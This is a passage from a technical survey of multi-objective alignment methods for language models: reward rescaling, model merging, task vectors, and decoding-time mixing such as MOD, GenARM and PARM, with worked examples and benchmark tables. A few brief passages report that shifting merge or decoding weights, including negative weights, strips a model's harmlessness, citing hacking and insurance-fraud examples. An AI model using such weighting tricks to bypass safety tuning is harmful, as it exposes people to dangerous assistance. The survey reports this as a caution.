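The fishing and wood-gathering task from the same study shows the difference. The agent can collect about 100 items in total, in any mix. With a weight of 0.8 on wood, collecting only wood gives a weighted sum of 80, while 80 wood and 20 fish give 68. So when ordinary PPO let one reward dominate, it was close to maximizing the weighted sum. MOC instead aims for roughly 80 wood and 20 fish. This is a reasonable reading of the weights here because both rewards count items and start from zero.

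Reward models for helpfulness and humour have no common unit and no natural zero, so He and colleagues rescale each reward to

(r − running mean) / (2 × running standard deviation) + 1.

An average answer then scores 1, so even an objective with a weight of 1 needs only an average reward. To match a weight of 0.5, the reward has to be one standard deviation below average, and to match 0.2, it has to be 1.6 standard deviations below. If both rewards are average and the weights are equal, D is 0.25, so the model is penalised for scoring too high on both.

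The targets also can't all be met. With two objectives and evenly spread weights, the weight on each objective averages 0.5, while the rescaled reward averages close to 1 as long as the running mean keeps up with the model. Adding a constant other than 1 would change every target without changing what anyone wants from the model.

In practice, the penalty increases the contrast between objectives. Suppose again that both rewards are average, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The first part of the objective pushes the two rewards up in proportion to 0.8 and 0.2, and the penalty pushes them down in proportion to 0.2 and 0.8. If c₁ and c₂ are equal, the net push is +0.3 on the favoured objective and −0.3 on the other. At equal weights, the two parts cancel. The penalty makes the model respond more strongly to the weights, but it can also lower a reward unnecessarily.

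### What Multi-Objective Control achieved

He et al. trained Llama 2 7B with 11 weight settings, from 0/1 to 1/0, for two pairs of objectives. They measured how well the weights controlled the balance between rewards with Kendall's tau, which compares the order of the weights with the order of the resulting balances. Tau is 1 if the orders agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| Method | Tau, humour and helpfulness | Tau, harmlessness and helpfulness | Hypervolume, humour and helpfulness | Hypervolume, harmlessness and helpfulness |
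|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOC | 1.00 | 1.00 | 14.2 | 10.2 |
| MORLHF | 1.00 | 1.00 | 6.8 | 9.0 |
| Averaged specialists | 1.00 | 0.96 | 6.1 | 8.9 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.78 | 0.91 | 6.7 | 9.3 |

He et al. say that MOC significantly outperforms all other methods on control, but it ties with MORLHF, which used a separate model for each of five weight settings. Its advantage in hypervolume is uneven, at more than double for humour and about 10% for harmlessness. Control was weaker when harmlessness, helpfulness and humour were combined. MOC's tau averaged 0.66, compared with 0.33 for Rewards-in-Context, but was only 0.51 for helpfulness.

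Tests on a Qwen2.5 7B model showed that both parts of the objective, the weighted sum and the penalty, contribute. The full objective gave a tau of 0.96 and a hypervolume of 10.9. Removing the penalty lowered these to 0.56 and 6.3. Using only the penalty gave 0.02 and 1.9, so matching rewards to weights gave no control on its own. These results fit the view that the penalty works by adding contrast to the weighted sum.

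Kendall's tau and hypervolume depend entirely on the reward models used to train the policy, and high values don't guarantee sensible answers. With humour and helpfulness weighted equally, one MOC model answered a question about approaching a crocodile by recommending magical enchantments and leather armour.

### Adding objectives to an existing ranking model

The methods described so far train on all the objectives at once. *COS-DPO* (Ren, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) starts from a problem in Amazon's product search that is closer to adding objectives. A ranking model already performs well on goals shared across the shop, and partner teams want to add their own for particular countries or product categories. The developers want to add these without retraining the whole ranker or making it much worse at its main task.

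COS-DPO trains a model that takes the weights on the new objectives as input, and minimises a weighted sum of DPO-style losses, one per new objective. The main objectives aren't in the sum. Only the penalty for moving away from the original ranker protects them, and a developer can adjust this protection after training. If s₀ is the original ranker's score for an item and s is the new one's,

(1 − 1/c)·s₀ + (1/c)·s

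is the score that training with a penalty c times as strong would ideally have produced. At c = 2 this is simply the average of the two scores. In a variant, the model takes the strength of the penalty for each new objective as a further input.

Ren and colleagues tested COS-DPO on public web-search data from Microsoft. The original model ranked pages by relevance, and the five added objectives were two click counts, the time users spent on a page and two quality scores. Over 11 weight settings, COS-DPO's hypervolume on the added objectives was 24% higher than that of separately trained models, the next best method. It averaged 0.43 for relevance, compared with 0.36–0.38 for the other methods, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking of the top ten results. However, 11 settings cover only a small part of the possible range for five objectives.

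For language models, Ren and colleagues turn the weights into numbers that scale eight trainable vectors placed before the prompt, so the model doesn't have to process the weights as text. On Alpaca-7B the hypervolume was 0.1689, almost the same as the 0.1687 from separate models. Both figures come from the loss on existing pairs of answers, so they don't show how the model's own answers change with the weights.

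### New weights, small changes and new objectives

Weight-conditioned models can handle weights that weren't used in training. He et al. tested MOC on four groups of randomly drawn weights, and tau was 1.00 in every group for both pairs of objectives, against 0.6–1.0 for Rewards-in-Context. MOC's training included both extremes, so all of the test weights lay between ones used in training. The results therefore support interpolation for the same objectives. MO-ODPO's published fronts are a weaker test because they use the same one-decimal weights as training.

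Small changes in the weights have less reliable effects, especially when the weights appear only in the prompt. Karouzos and Aletras built their own versions of several methods and compared them on helpfulness and harmlessness using Qwen3.5-9B. They tested 11 weight settings and counted a reversal whenever an objective's weight rose but its average score fell.

| Method | Range of helpfulness scores | Range of harmlessness scores | Reversals, helpfulness | Reversals, harmlessness |
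|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in the prompt | 0.30 | 0.38 | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| LambdaMix | 1.93 | 1.98 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Moving the prompt weights from one extreme to the other changed helpfulness by only 0.30 points. LambdaMix produced a wider range with the same model and rewards, which shows that the objectives conflicted enough to allow more control. MOC had followed the weights well in its own study, but on this model it responded even less than plain prompt conditioning. It came closer to LambdaMix on the smaller Qwen3-4B. Karouzos and Aletras adapted all the methods to GRPO, so the original versions might do better. They also scored only one answer per test prompt, so sampling noise could explain some of the reversals. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that weights in their own method can guide the outcome but not guarantee it. Changing a weight from 0.5 to 0.6 may have no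 visible effect or the wrong effect.

Adding an objective usually requires more training. If a developer puts "Cites sources: 0.2" in front of the prompt, the words may affect the output, but the model hasn't been trained to use that number as a weight for citations. The old weights would also have to sum to 0.8, a total that never occurred in training. With Rewards-in-Context, the developer has to score the old data for citations, add those scores to the prompts and repeat the fine-tuning. MO-ODPO and MOC need a reward model for citations and further training on weights for all three objectives. LambdaMix also needs a third adapter, trained to work in mixtures with the other two.

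## Merging models trained on separate objectives

Merging removes the joint training that LambdaMix needs. The developer trains one specialist per objective, each from the same starting model and on its own reward only, and then averages their parameters. If θ_k is the full list of parameters of specialist k, the merged model is

θ = c₁·θ₁ + … + c_K·θ_K,

where the merge coefficients c₁ to c_K are non-negative and sum to one. Suppose a certain parameter is 0.30 in the helpfulness specialist and 0.10 in the brevity specialist. With coefficients of 0.75 and 0.25, it becomes 0.25 in the merged model, and the same rule applies to every other parameter. The result is one model of the original size, and a different balance needs only a different average.

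To add an objective, such as citing sources, the developer trains one new specialist from the same starting model and leaves the existing specialists unchanged. The developer then adds a term for the new specialist to the sum and scales down the old coefficients to make room for it.

### Why averaging can work

A language model's output depends on its parameters in a very nonlinear way, so averaging the parameters of two good models can easily produce a bad one, and usually does when the two were trained from scratch. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) argues that a shared starting model prevents this, because fine-tuning moves the specialists only a short way from it and from each other. The method requires a property the paper calls linear mode connectivity, which means that the merged model scores at least as high on every objective as the weighted average of the specialists'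 scores, with the merge coefficients as the weights.

The developer would get that weighted average by picking a specialist at random for each prompt, with the coefficients as probabilities. So the condition requires merging to be no worse than sending a random three quarters of the prompts to one specialist and the rest to the other. Rame and colleagues prove that the condition holds approximately in a simplified case with quadratic rewards, but for real networks it is an empirical finding.

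The formula for the best policy suggests another reason merging can work. When parameters change only a little, the model's log-probabilities change almost in proportion, so averaging parameters is close to averaging log-probabilities. For ideal specialists, averaging the log-probabilities of whole answers gives the best policy for the weighted sum, as weighted distillation does. In the earlier three-answer example, the helpfulness specialist gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.315, 0.628 and 0.057, and the brevity specialist gives them 0.385, 0.104 and 0.511. Multiplying each answer's two probabilities, taking the square root and normalising gives 0.45, 0.33 and 0.22, the same as training with equal weights. The match is looser in practice because real specialists aren't ideal and a merged model combines them one token at a time.

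### Rewarded Soups

Rame and colleagues tested the method, which they named Rewarded Soups, on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with LoRA adapters and PPO. The tasks were summarising news and Reddit posts, answering technical questions, writing film reviews and acting as a helpful assistant. For each task they trained two specialists, each on a different public reward model, and merged them in different proportions. They compared the merged models with models trained on a weighted combination of the two rewards.

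The two fronts had much the same shape. Rame and colleagues measured the area between each front and an ideal point, so lower is better, unlike with the usual hypervolume. On news summaries, training on the weighted reward did better, scoring 0.340 against 0.367 for merging. On Reddit posts, merging did slightly better, at 1.176 against 1.186. Merging needed two training runs for the whole front, whereas the weighted reward needed a separate run for each weighting. In the assistant task, Rame and colleagues also averaged four specialist models equally and still got a reasonable trade-off.

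They found similar results for image captioning, image generation, answering questions about images and controlling a simulated walking robot. In image generation, where the two rewards were aesthetic scores, giving the second specialist 10% or 20% of the weight improved even the score that the first had been trained on. Averaging worked less well for locating objects in pictures, where an equal average of three specialists, for small, medium and large objects, only recovered the starting model's performance.

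These results are from 2023 and were scored mostly by the rewards used in training. In a more recent comparison by He and colleagues, averaged specialists did slightly worse than MORLHF. Personalized Soups, a related method from Jang, Kim and colleagues, merges parameters after training to adapt a model to individual users.

### Task vectors

It is often easier to work with the change that fine-tuning made than with the finished specialist. The task vector of specialist k is

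v_k = θ_k − θ₀,

where θ₀ is the starting model. Merging then means adding scaled task vectors to the starting model:

θ = θ₀ + c₁·v₁ + … + c_K·v_K.

If the coefficients sum to one, this is the same as averaging the specialists, but they don't have to. A developer can add two task vectors at full strength, or use a negative coefficient to move the model away from a behaviour. If an earlier round of training made answers too short and the developer has the models from before and after it, subtracting 0.3 times the difference between their weights would undo part of that training without any new data. This relies on the model's behaviour changing roughly in proportion to its weights, so large positive or negative coefficients are risky.

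Task vectors tend to be small. In *MAP*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) summed the absolute values of the parameters in each of eight task vectors and found that each total was between 1.1% and 1.7% of the total for the image model they came from.

The freedom to choose the coefficients' total matters more as the number of specialists grows, because an equal average of eight models keeps only an eighth of each one's change. *Pareto Merging* (Chen and Kwok, 2024) reports an average accuracy of 90.5% for eight separate specialist image classifiers. Averaging their parameters equally gave 65.8%. Adding their task vectors with a larger common coefficient gave 69.1%, still more than 20 points below the separate specialists.

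### A trap with adapters

Developers who merge LoRA specialists have to average the changes BA that the adapters make to the model, not the factors B and A separately.

In the simplest case, each factor is a single number. One adapter has factors (1, 1) and the other has (−1, −1). Both produce a change of 1, because 1 × 1 = 1 and (−1) × (−1) = 1. The average of the two changes is therefore also 1. But the averaged factors are (0, 0), so the merged adapter produces a change of 0.

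With matrices, averaging the factors of two adapters gives

½(B₁ + B₂) · ½(A₁ + A₂) = ¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁),

while the correct average is ½(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂). The first expression halves the contribution of each specialist and adds two cross terms that nobody trained. In the example, the cross terms are both −1 and cancel everything else.

The simplest fix is to multiply each adapter's B and A matrices and add the weighted results to the model's weight matrix. To keep the result as an adapter, the developer can place the scaled B matrices side by side and stack the A matrices vertically. This gives the exact weighted sum, but two adapters of rank 8 become one of rank 16. A third option is to start every specialist from the same A and keep it fixed during training. Since only B then differs, averaging the factors gives the same result as averaging the changes.

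### When merging fails

Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models*, used supervised fine-tuning to train a mathematics specialist and a coding specialist from Qwen3-4B-Base, on 10,000 examples each, and then merged them. As they raised the coding specialist's share of the merged model, coding improved but accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, fell from about 85% to below 50%. At no share in between did the merged model come close to matching both specialists at once.

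Part of this loss comes from the coding specialist, which scored only 54% on MATH-500 because training on code alone had damaged its mathematical ability before the merge. The choice of coefficients also makes a large difference. When Kim and colleagues merged three specialists, including one for following instructions, and chose the coefficients by grid search, the plain merge scored 83.1% on MATH-500, close to the mathematics specialist's 84.4%.

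The other failure is harder to fix by adjusting each specialist's share of the merge. One specialist had learned to answer briefly and the other to reason at length before answering. The merged model was supposed to do either on request, but it wrote long answers to both kinds of request or short answers to both, depending on which specialist had the larger share. This is a problem for objectives such as brevity if users need to switch them on and off.

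Kim and colleagues attribute both failures to specialists drifting too far apart. To limit this, they train each specialist on a mixture, for example 70% mathematics and 30% code for one and the reverse for the other. The full method merges the specialists after a short round of training, uses the merged model as the next starting point, and adjusts the mixtures according to how different merges performed. This gave the best average over five benchmarks for both models they tested, with the largest gains in following instructions. On MATH-500, however, it scored 82.4% with Qwen3-4B, slightly below the plain merge. Models trained on mixtures also kept long and short answers separate.

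Training every specialist on some data for every objective makes merging somewhat less convenient, because a new objective then affects all the specialists. Mixing the data may also be less necessary after reinforcement learning, since Shenfeld and colleagues found that training on a model's own answers causes less forgetting. Kim and colleagues did not test specialists trained that way.

Other methods leave the specialists unchanged and adjust how they combine them. If one specialist raises a parameter by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.2, an equal average leaves a change of 0.05, and the merged model loses most of what both learned. TIES, a common method from 2023, drops the smallest changes, chooses one direction for each parameter, and averages only the changes in that direction. *MAPES* (2026) instead gives more weight to a specialist's changes when they point in the direction where a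 small step would most reduce that specialist's own preference loss. Finding this direction requires preference pairs for each objective.

None of these methods is reliably best. *Merge and Conquer* (2026) merged language-adapted models with instruction-following ones. Plain linear merging performed best for most combinations of language and task but worst for Basque. Increasing the language-adapted model's share of the merge also tended to weaken instruction following.

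### Preference weights and merge coefficients

The best merge coefficients may differ from a user's preference weights, since the coefficients apply to parameters and the weights apply to rewards. Rame and colleagues nevertheless found that using the preference weights as coefficients was close to optimal for two captioning rewards. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) also uses preference weights directly, but infers them from a user's choices.

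Suppose c is the share of the helpfulness specialist and 1 − c the share of the harmlessness specialist. Let the merged model's rewards be

helpfulness = 1 − (1 − c)², harmlessness = 1 − 4c².

Both specialists score 1 on their own objective, but the harmlessness score falls four times as fast as the helpfulness score when the model moves away from the corresponding specialist. With equal preference weights, a share of c = 0.5 gives 0.75 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, an average of 0.375. The best share is c = 0.2, which gives 0.36 for helpfulness and 0.84 for harmlessness, an average of 0.6. In general, if w is the preference weight on helpfulness, the best share is w / (w + 4(1 − w)). It would equal w only if both scores fell at the same rate, which would replace the 4 with a 1.

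Specialists can also differ in how far they moved from the starting model. A specialist trained for longer or with a smaller KL penalty usually has a larger task vector, so the same coefficient gives it more influence. The best coefficients can depend on the prompt too. A dangerous question may need a large coefficient on the harmlessness specialist, while a harmless question gains little from it.

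Kong, Staab and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Soups*, tried to measure how much reward is lost by using the preference weights as merging coefficients. They merged specialists based on Llama 2 7B in many different proportions, scored the answers, and picked the best proportions separately for each prompt. Compared with using the preference weights directly, this raised the weighted reward by up to 13.1% for helpfulness and safety, and by up to 24.7% for three summary objectives.

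These figures are upper limits, because the best share was chosen after seeing the scores, and they probably overstate the problem. Even when all the preference weight was on one summary objective, where the natural choice is to use that specialist alone, picking the best share for each prompt raised the reward by 4% to 19%. Some of that gain may come from choosing the best of many answers, which would help even if the coefficients made no difference.

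### Searching for better coefficients

The direct approach is to try many sets of coefficients and test each merged model, but this soon becomes expensive. MAP tests a limited number and fits a simple formula to the results. For each objective, it approximates the merged model's score as a quadratic function of the coefficients. With two specialists, the formula is

score ≈ e + b₁c₁ + b₂c₂ + a₁c₁² + a₂c₂² + a₃c₁c₂.

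The last term lets the effect of one specialist depend on how much of the other is present. Each objective's formula has six fitted numbers for two specialists and 45 for eight. For a score with fixed limits, such as accuracy, MAP passes the formula's result through a logistic function. MAP then searches for the Pareto front using only the formulas, which takes very little computation. The developer can pick a point on the front for any preference weights without testing more models.

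Li and colleagues tested MAP mainly on image classifiers. The table gives the weighted average accuracy, averaged over 20 random sets of preference weights.

| Method | 2 tasks | 4 tasks | 8 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate specialists, no merging | 75.8% | 82.4% | 90.6% |
| Preference weights as coefficients | 69.2% | 68.7% | 68.2% |
| TIES | 69.3% | 71.8% | 72.2% |
| MAP | 70.7% | 72.8% | 73.0% |

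MAP's advantage over using the preference weights directly grew from 1.5 points with two tasks to almost five with eight. Some of this advantage may arise because MAP's coefficients don't have to sum to one. MAP led TIES by only about a point, although TIES doesn't use the user's preferences. MAP tested 30 merged models for two tasks and 250 for eight. The quadratic formula also fits less well as tasks are added, explaining 95% of the variation in scores with two and 87% with eight.

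Chen and Kwok's Pareto Merging adds trainable parameters instead of searching only for merging coefficients. It first merges the specialists into one fixed model, then adds a small low-rank change for each objective, scaled by the preference weights. It trains these changes together, drawing the preference weights at random. The developer can then discard the specialists. For two image classifiers, this left 114.0 million parameters to store, compared with 226.7 million when keeping both specialists for later averaging.

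Training minimises a smoothed version of the largest weighted shortfall, where each objective's weighted shortfall is its distance from the best possible score multiplied by its preference weight. This can reach the non-convex parts of a front that weighted sums miss. In the three-answer example, A falls 1.2 short of the maximum of 2 on both objectives, so at equal weights its largest weighted shortfall is 0.6. B and C each fall 2 short on one objective, so their largest weighted shortfall is 1 and A ranks first.

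Pareto Merging helps more when it has data to train on. Without data, it optimizes the merged model to stay close to every specialist's parameters, and for eight classifiers with equal weights it raised average accuracy only from 69.1% to 69.2%. With unlabelled test images, it trains the model to make more confident predictions. Adding it to AdaMerging, which already learns its coefficients this way, raised accuracy from 80.1% to 84.9%. MAP scored 71.5% in the same comparison, but it adjusts only a few coefficients.

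Chen and Kwok left language models for future work, and it is unclear how well this would carry over to them. Confidence is a useful signal for classifying images, but a confident answer isn't necessarily helpful or harmless. A developer would probably have to train the added parameters on rewards instead, which would bring back much of the work that merging was meant to avoid.

Kong and colleagues' method, Evolutionary Soups, uses rewards and lets the coefficients vary within an answer. At each layer, a small network takes the model's internal state as input and sets the adapters' coefficients for that layer. The method adds the adapters' outputs, which avoids the problem with averaged factors. An evolutionary search produces a set of these networks with different trade-offs, and the developer picks one according to the preference weights.

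On all three tasks, with two or three objectives each, this gave a higher average weighted reward than Rewarded Soups and the other methods that don't retrain for each balance. MORLHF still did better on the assistant task. On the helpfulness and safety task, using the same shares for all layers gave a much worse Pareto front, even when the shares depended on the prompt. Being able to change the balance can also be dangerous. With all the weight on helpfulness, the merged model gave operational advice in response to a question about hacking a computer network, but it refused when the weights were equal. Anyone who has the specialist models and can set the coefficients can make this change without any training.

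### Merging many specialists

The evidence for language models mostly involves only a few specialists. Kim and colleagues merged at most three, Kong and colleagues tested at most three objectives, and Rame and colleagues' language experiments stopped at four. Ma and colleagues summed three task vectors and kept most of the specialists' gains, a much better result than merging the eight image classifiers produced. However, the models and tasks are too different to show how much of the loss from merging is due to the number of specialists.

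Finding coefficients also gets harder as specialists are added. Adding a ninth specialist to MAP raises the number of fitted values from 45 to 55 for every objective, including the old ones. For larger sets, Li and colleagues suggest merging in pairs and then merging the results, which made the search about 250 times faster for eight tasks. However, this method requires knowing the user's preferences before merging starts, and it no longer produces the full Pareto front. A developer adding one objective to a model with many would do better to treat the existing model as a single starting point, train one specialist from it, and search for one new coefficient. The balance among the old objectives then comes from the existing model, so the developer has to retest every old objective at each value of the coefficient.

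## Changing the balance while the model generates

Decoding-time methods set the balance between objectives during generation, whereas merging sets it beforehand. Two users of the same model can therefore have different objective weights at the same time.

### Instructions in the prompt

The simplest option is to tell the model what to do, for example "Be thorough, but keep it short." This needs no training or reward model, and you can add an objective by adding a sentence to the prompt.

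In *MATO*, Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026) compared such instructions with their decoding-time method of the same name. They used 945 questions, each with four equally weighted preferences from a list of 107. GPT-4o graded how well the answers met each preference, from 1 to 5. The table gives the average grades.

| Model | No instructions | Instructions in the prompt | MATO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2.58 | 2.78 | 2.99 |
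| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.78 | 3.07 | 3.23 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.66 | 4.19 | 4.30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.36 | 3.97 | 4.08 |

Plain instructions achieved more than four fifths of MATO's improvement for both 8-billion-parameter models, but only half for the smallest model. More elaborate methods may therefore add less as models get better at following instructions, though this comparison covers only four models.

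Instructions are less effective at setting the relative importance of objectives. Luo and colleagues also varied the weights on helpfulness and humour in steps of 0.2 and wrote them into the prompt. The answers scored well but were unevenly spread along the Pareto front. Methods that train on the objectives, such as MORLHF and Rewards-in-Context, gave evenly spread results but lower scores overall. Karouzos and Aletras found that even training a model to use weights in its prompt doesn't guarantee much control. The main argument for the other decoding-time methods is therefore that they offer control over the weights.

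### Mixing the specialists' predictions

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, start from the same specialists as merging but combine their predictions instead of their parameters. If q_k is the policy of specialist k, their method, Multi-Objective Decoding (MOD), aims for

q(y | x) ∝ q₁(y | x)^w₁ · … · q_K(y | x)^w_K,

where ∝ means that the right-hand side still has to be divided by its total over all answers.

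For ideal specialists and whole answers, this is exactly the policy that training on the weighted sum of rewards would produce, as in weighted distillation. Each ideal specialist gives an answer the probability p·exp(r_k/β)/Z_k, where p is the reference model's probability for that answer. Raising these probabilities to the powers w_k and multiplying them leaves a single factor of p, because the weights sum to one. The exponents add up to the weighted sum of rewards divided by β. Each Z_k is the same for every answer, so normalisation cancels it.

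In the three-answer example, mixing the two specialists at equal weights gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.45, 0.33 and 0.22, the same as direct optimisation. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give 0.38, 0.51 and 0.10, which also match direct optimisation at those weights.

Listing every possible answer is infeasible, so MOD applies the rule one token at a time. Each specialist takes the prompt and the answer so far as input, and MOD picks the token with the highest weighted product of the specialists' probabilities. The specialists can differ in size and architecture as long as they split text into the same tokens. Merging, by comparison, requires identical architectures and a shared starting model.

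The 2024 experiments used models of the Llama 2 generation. With helpfulness, harmlessness and humour weighted equally, MOD's overall reward was 12.8% higher than that of merged specialists. MORLHF balanced harmlessness and humour better, however, and MODPO was slightly ahead on safety. Shi and colleagues also mixed three existing models, one tuned for coding, one for safety and one for general answer quality.

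| Model | Reasoning | Mathematics | Toxic answers | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model, 7B | 49.1% | 33.0% | 5.0% | 41.7% |
| Safety model, 13B | 48.3% | 45.5% | 0.0% | 26.2% |
| General model, 13B | 49.4% | 49.5% | 1.1% | 27.4% |
| MOD, nearly equal weights | 55.7% | 48.5% | 0.01% | 22.0% |
| MOD, weights 0.75/0.10/0.15 | 53.0% | 44.0% | 0.6% | 45.1% |

With nearly equal weights, the mixture was worse at coding than any of the three models. Giving the coding model a weight of 0.75 made the mixture better than all three. Trying new weights takes no training, so a developer can search for a set that works.

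MOD also accepts negative weights. With a weight of 2 on helpfulness and −1 on harmlessness, the harmlessness score fell from −8.3 to −12.0. In Shi and colleagues' example, merging with negative weights produced only a repeated word. As with merging, anyone who has the specialists can use MOD to make the model more harmful without training it.

### Why token-by-token mixing is approximate

Suppose B and C begin with the same token and A begins with a different one. The helpfulness specialist gives the shared token a probability of 0.685, mostly because it leads to B. The brevity specialist gives it 0.615, mostly because it leads to C. Mixing these predictions equally gives 0.65, although B and C together should get only 0.55. The model then chooses between B and C at the second token.

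| Answer | Mixed as whole answers | Mixed token by token |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| C | 0.22 | 0.26 |

Token-by-token mixing makes B the most probable answer instead of A, because each specialist's probability for a token is based on that specialist writing the rest of the answer. With β = 1, the shared token is worth 1.58 points to the helpfulness specialist and 1.27 to the brevity specialist, an average of 1.42. But B and C both have a weighted reward of 1, so the token should be worth only 1. With non-negative weights, the error can only make an opening look better than it is, and this happens when the specialists favour different ways of continuing it.

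MOD picks the most probable token at each step, which can cause a further error. In this example, it always produces B. Even with the correct probabilities, it would choose the shared token, which has probability 0.55, and never produce A, the most probable whole answer. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that decoding one token at a time may reduce performance.

### Spectral Souping

Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Souping*, a paper from Google DeepMind, also mix the specialists' predictions but don't use the preference weights as the mixing coefficients. For each possible next token a, let Q_k(a) be its value for objective k, including the value of the best way to continue. The mixed policy is

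q(a) ∝ p(a) · exp((λ₁·Q₁(a) + … + λ_K·Q_K(a)) / β′),

where the coefficients λ_k come from a user's feedback and β′ plays the role of β. The λ_k don't have to sum to one and can be negative.

This can correct the error in the example. With equal preference weights and β′ = 1, setting each coefficient to 0.16 instead of 0.5 gives the correct probabilities of 0.45, 0.33 and 0.22.

Whether suitable coefficients exist in general depends on two assumptions. The first is that every reward is a linear function of the reference model's internal features. The second is that what happens next depends only on a limited number of recent steps, which Chow and colleagues justify by the limited context window of language models. They derive from these assumptions that the values Q are also linear in the features. Each objective then corresponds to a vector, and a new user's ideal policy can be matched if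 the vector for that user's objective is a combination of the specialists' vectors.

They prove an upper bound on how much worse the mixture can be than a policy trained for that user. It has three parts:

- the error in building the user's vector from the specialists' vectors,
- the mismatch between the user's preference weights and the sizes of the coefficients, scaled to sum to one,
- a penalty for negative coefficients.

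With enough varied specialists, the first part vanishes, but the other two can remain. In the example, preference weights of 0.8 and 0.2 require coefficients of roughly 0.61 and 0.005 to reproduce the ideal policy. Scaled to sum to one, these coefficients are 99% and 1%, so the mismatch term is well above zero even though the policy is exactly right. The paper's introduction says that the method gets arbitrarily close to a fully fine-tuned policy, but the theorem doesn't prove this, as the paper acknowledges after the proof.

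Chow and colleagues tested Gemma 3 models with up to 4 billion parameters on three tasks, each with five simulated users whose preferences were not used to train the specialists. On general questions, Spectral Souping achieved 83% of the performance of a 4-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning for each user. It achieved 88% on writing prompts for an image generator and 72% on sleep coaching. It also beat Personalized Soups, which merges parameters.

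These results used 30, 32 and 15 specialists respectively. Performance fell sharply with fewer than 7 on general questions, 5 on image prompts and 13 on sleep coaching. The general questions involved only four rated qualities, so one specialist per quality may not be enough. The experiments changed all the intermediate layers, whereas the theory covers only changes to the output layer.

### Small reward models that guide each token

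MOD and Spectral Souping need specialists that can write good answers themselves. Another approach generates text with the unchanged base model and uses a smaller model to steer it. An ordinary reward model is a poor guide because it has learned to score complete answers and often scores unfinished ones inaccurately. Completing the answer for every candidate token before scoring it would take far too much computation.

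*GenARM* (2024) solves this with a reward model that is itself a language model. Its reward for an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities it gives to the answer's tokens, so every token has its own score. Training uses ordinary preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry loss. During generation, GenARM multiplies the base model's probability for each token by the reward model's probability raised to the power 1/β. With several objectives, it uses a separate reward model for each objective k and raises that model's probability to the power w_k/β.

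For example, suppose the base model gives two possible next tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, while a brevity reward model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. With β = 1, the products are 0.12 and 0.32, which normalize to 0.27 and 0.73. Adding a helpfulness reward model that gives 0.7 and 0.3, and weighting each reward model by 0.5, changes the result to 0.53 and 0.47. To add a third objective, the developer trains one more small reward model without retraining the others.

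*PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) argues that separately trained reward models can conflict when combined, and replaces them with one reward model that takes the preference weights as input. According to *UniARM* (2026), GenARM uses the weights to combine the outputs of separate reward models, while PARM uses them to combine parts of a single model's parameters.

PARM conditions on the objective weights through an adapter of the form BWA, which puts a small matrix W between LoRA's two thin matrices. One part of W is the same for all objective weights, and a linear layer computes the other part from them. Like other weight-conditioned models, PARM is trained on randomly drawn objective weights and needs more training to add a new objective. Its training loss is a weighted sum of preference losses.

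The table shows hypervolumes, which are comparable only within a row. In the last two rows, MOD refers to a variant in which small specialist models guide the larger model.

| Task and base model | Size of guiding model | Merged specialists | MOD | GenARM | PARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, Alpaca-7B | 7B | 69.8 | 90.0 | 99.3 | 113.4 |
| Safety, Alpaca-65B | 7B | – | 96.6 | 114.8 | 121.7 |
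| Assistant, Llama 2 7B | 1.1B | – | 42.9 | 44.4 | 82.1 |

PARM outperforms GenARM by 6–14% on safety and by much more on the three-objective assistant task. On the 7-billion-parameter safety task, PARM was trained for two passes through the data and GenARM for one, which may explain some of the difference. The 65-billion-parameter result is the most useful in practice because it suggests that a developer can steer a model too large to fine-tune.

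Lin and colleagues also report how well the answers match the weights, but they measure this by the average weighted reward. That average rises whenever rewards rise, so it doesn't isolate how well the weights control the answers. In one example, the model was asked how to commit insurance fraud without getting caught. It complied when all the weight was on helpfulness and refused when all of it was on harmlessness. At equal weights, it offered to give tips on avoiding detection, then advised making only accurate claims.

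### Choosing the best of several answers or steps

Best-of-n sampling can test a reward before training, and it also works at decoding time. The model generates n complete answers and the user gets the one with the highest weighted sum of rewards, so no reward model has to score partial answers. The method works with any model that can produce several answers, and the developer can rerank the same answers with different weights.

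In the running example, suppose the reference model writes four answers and the weights are 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on brevity. Best-of-n selects B whenever it appears among the four, which happens 76% of the time, and selects A in almost all other cases. At equal weights, A has the lowest weighted reward, so best-of-n selects it only when all four answers are A, which happens 6% of the time. Best-of-n thus handles compromise answers as poorly as other uses of a weighted sum.

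It also can't reliably find answers that the model almost never writes. An answer with a probability of 0.0001 has about a 50% chance of appearing at least once in 7,000 samples.

*Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to parts of an answer. In its framework, MAHALO, the model generates several versions of the next step, a process reward model (one trained to evaluate unfinished work) scores them, and generation continues from the highest-scoring one. A step is a block of reasoning in mathematics, a sentence or paragraph in general answers, and a turn of dialogue in tutoring.

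For mathematics, the training scores reflect whether a step is sound and how often solutions continued from it are correct. Where no automatic check exists, a language model judges the continuations or the unfinished dialogue. For general answers, Shen and colleagues instead use a reward model trained on complete answers.

The table shows what happened when one process reward model at a time guided a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

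| Guidance | Mathematics, accuracy | Mathematics, engagement | Tutoring, accuracy | Tutoring, engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Accuracy | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.27 |
| Engagement | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.47 |

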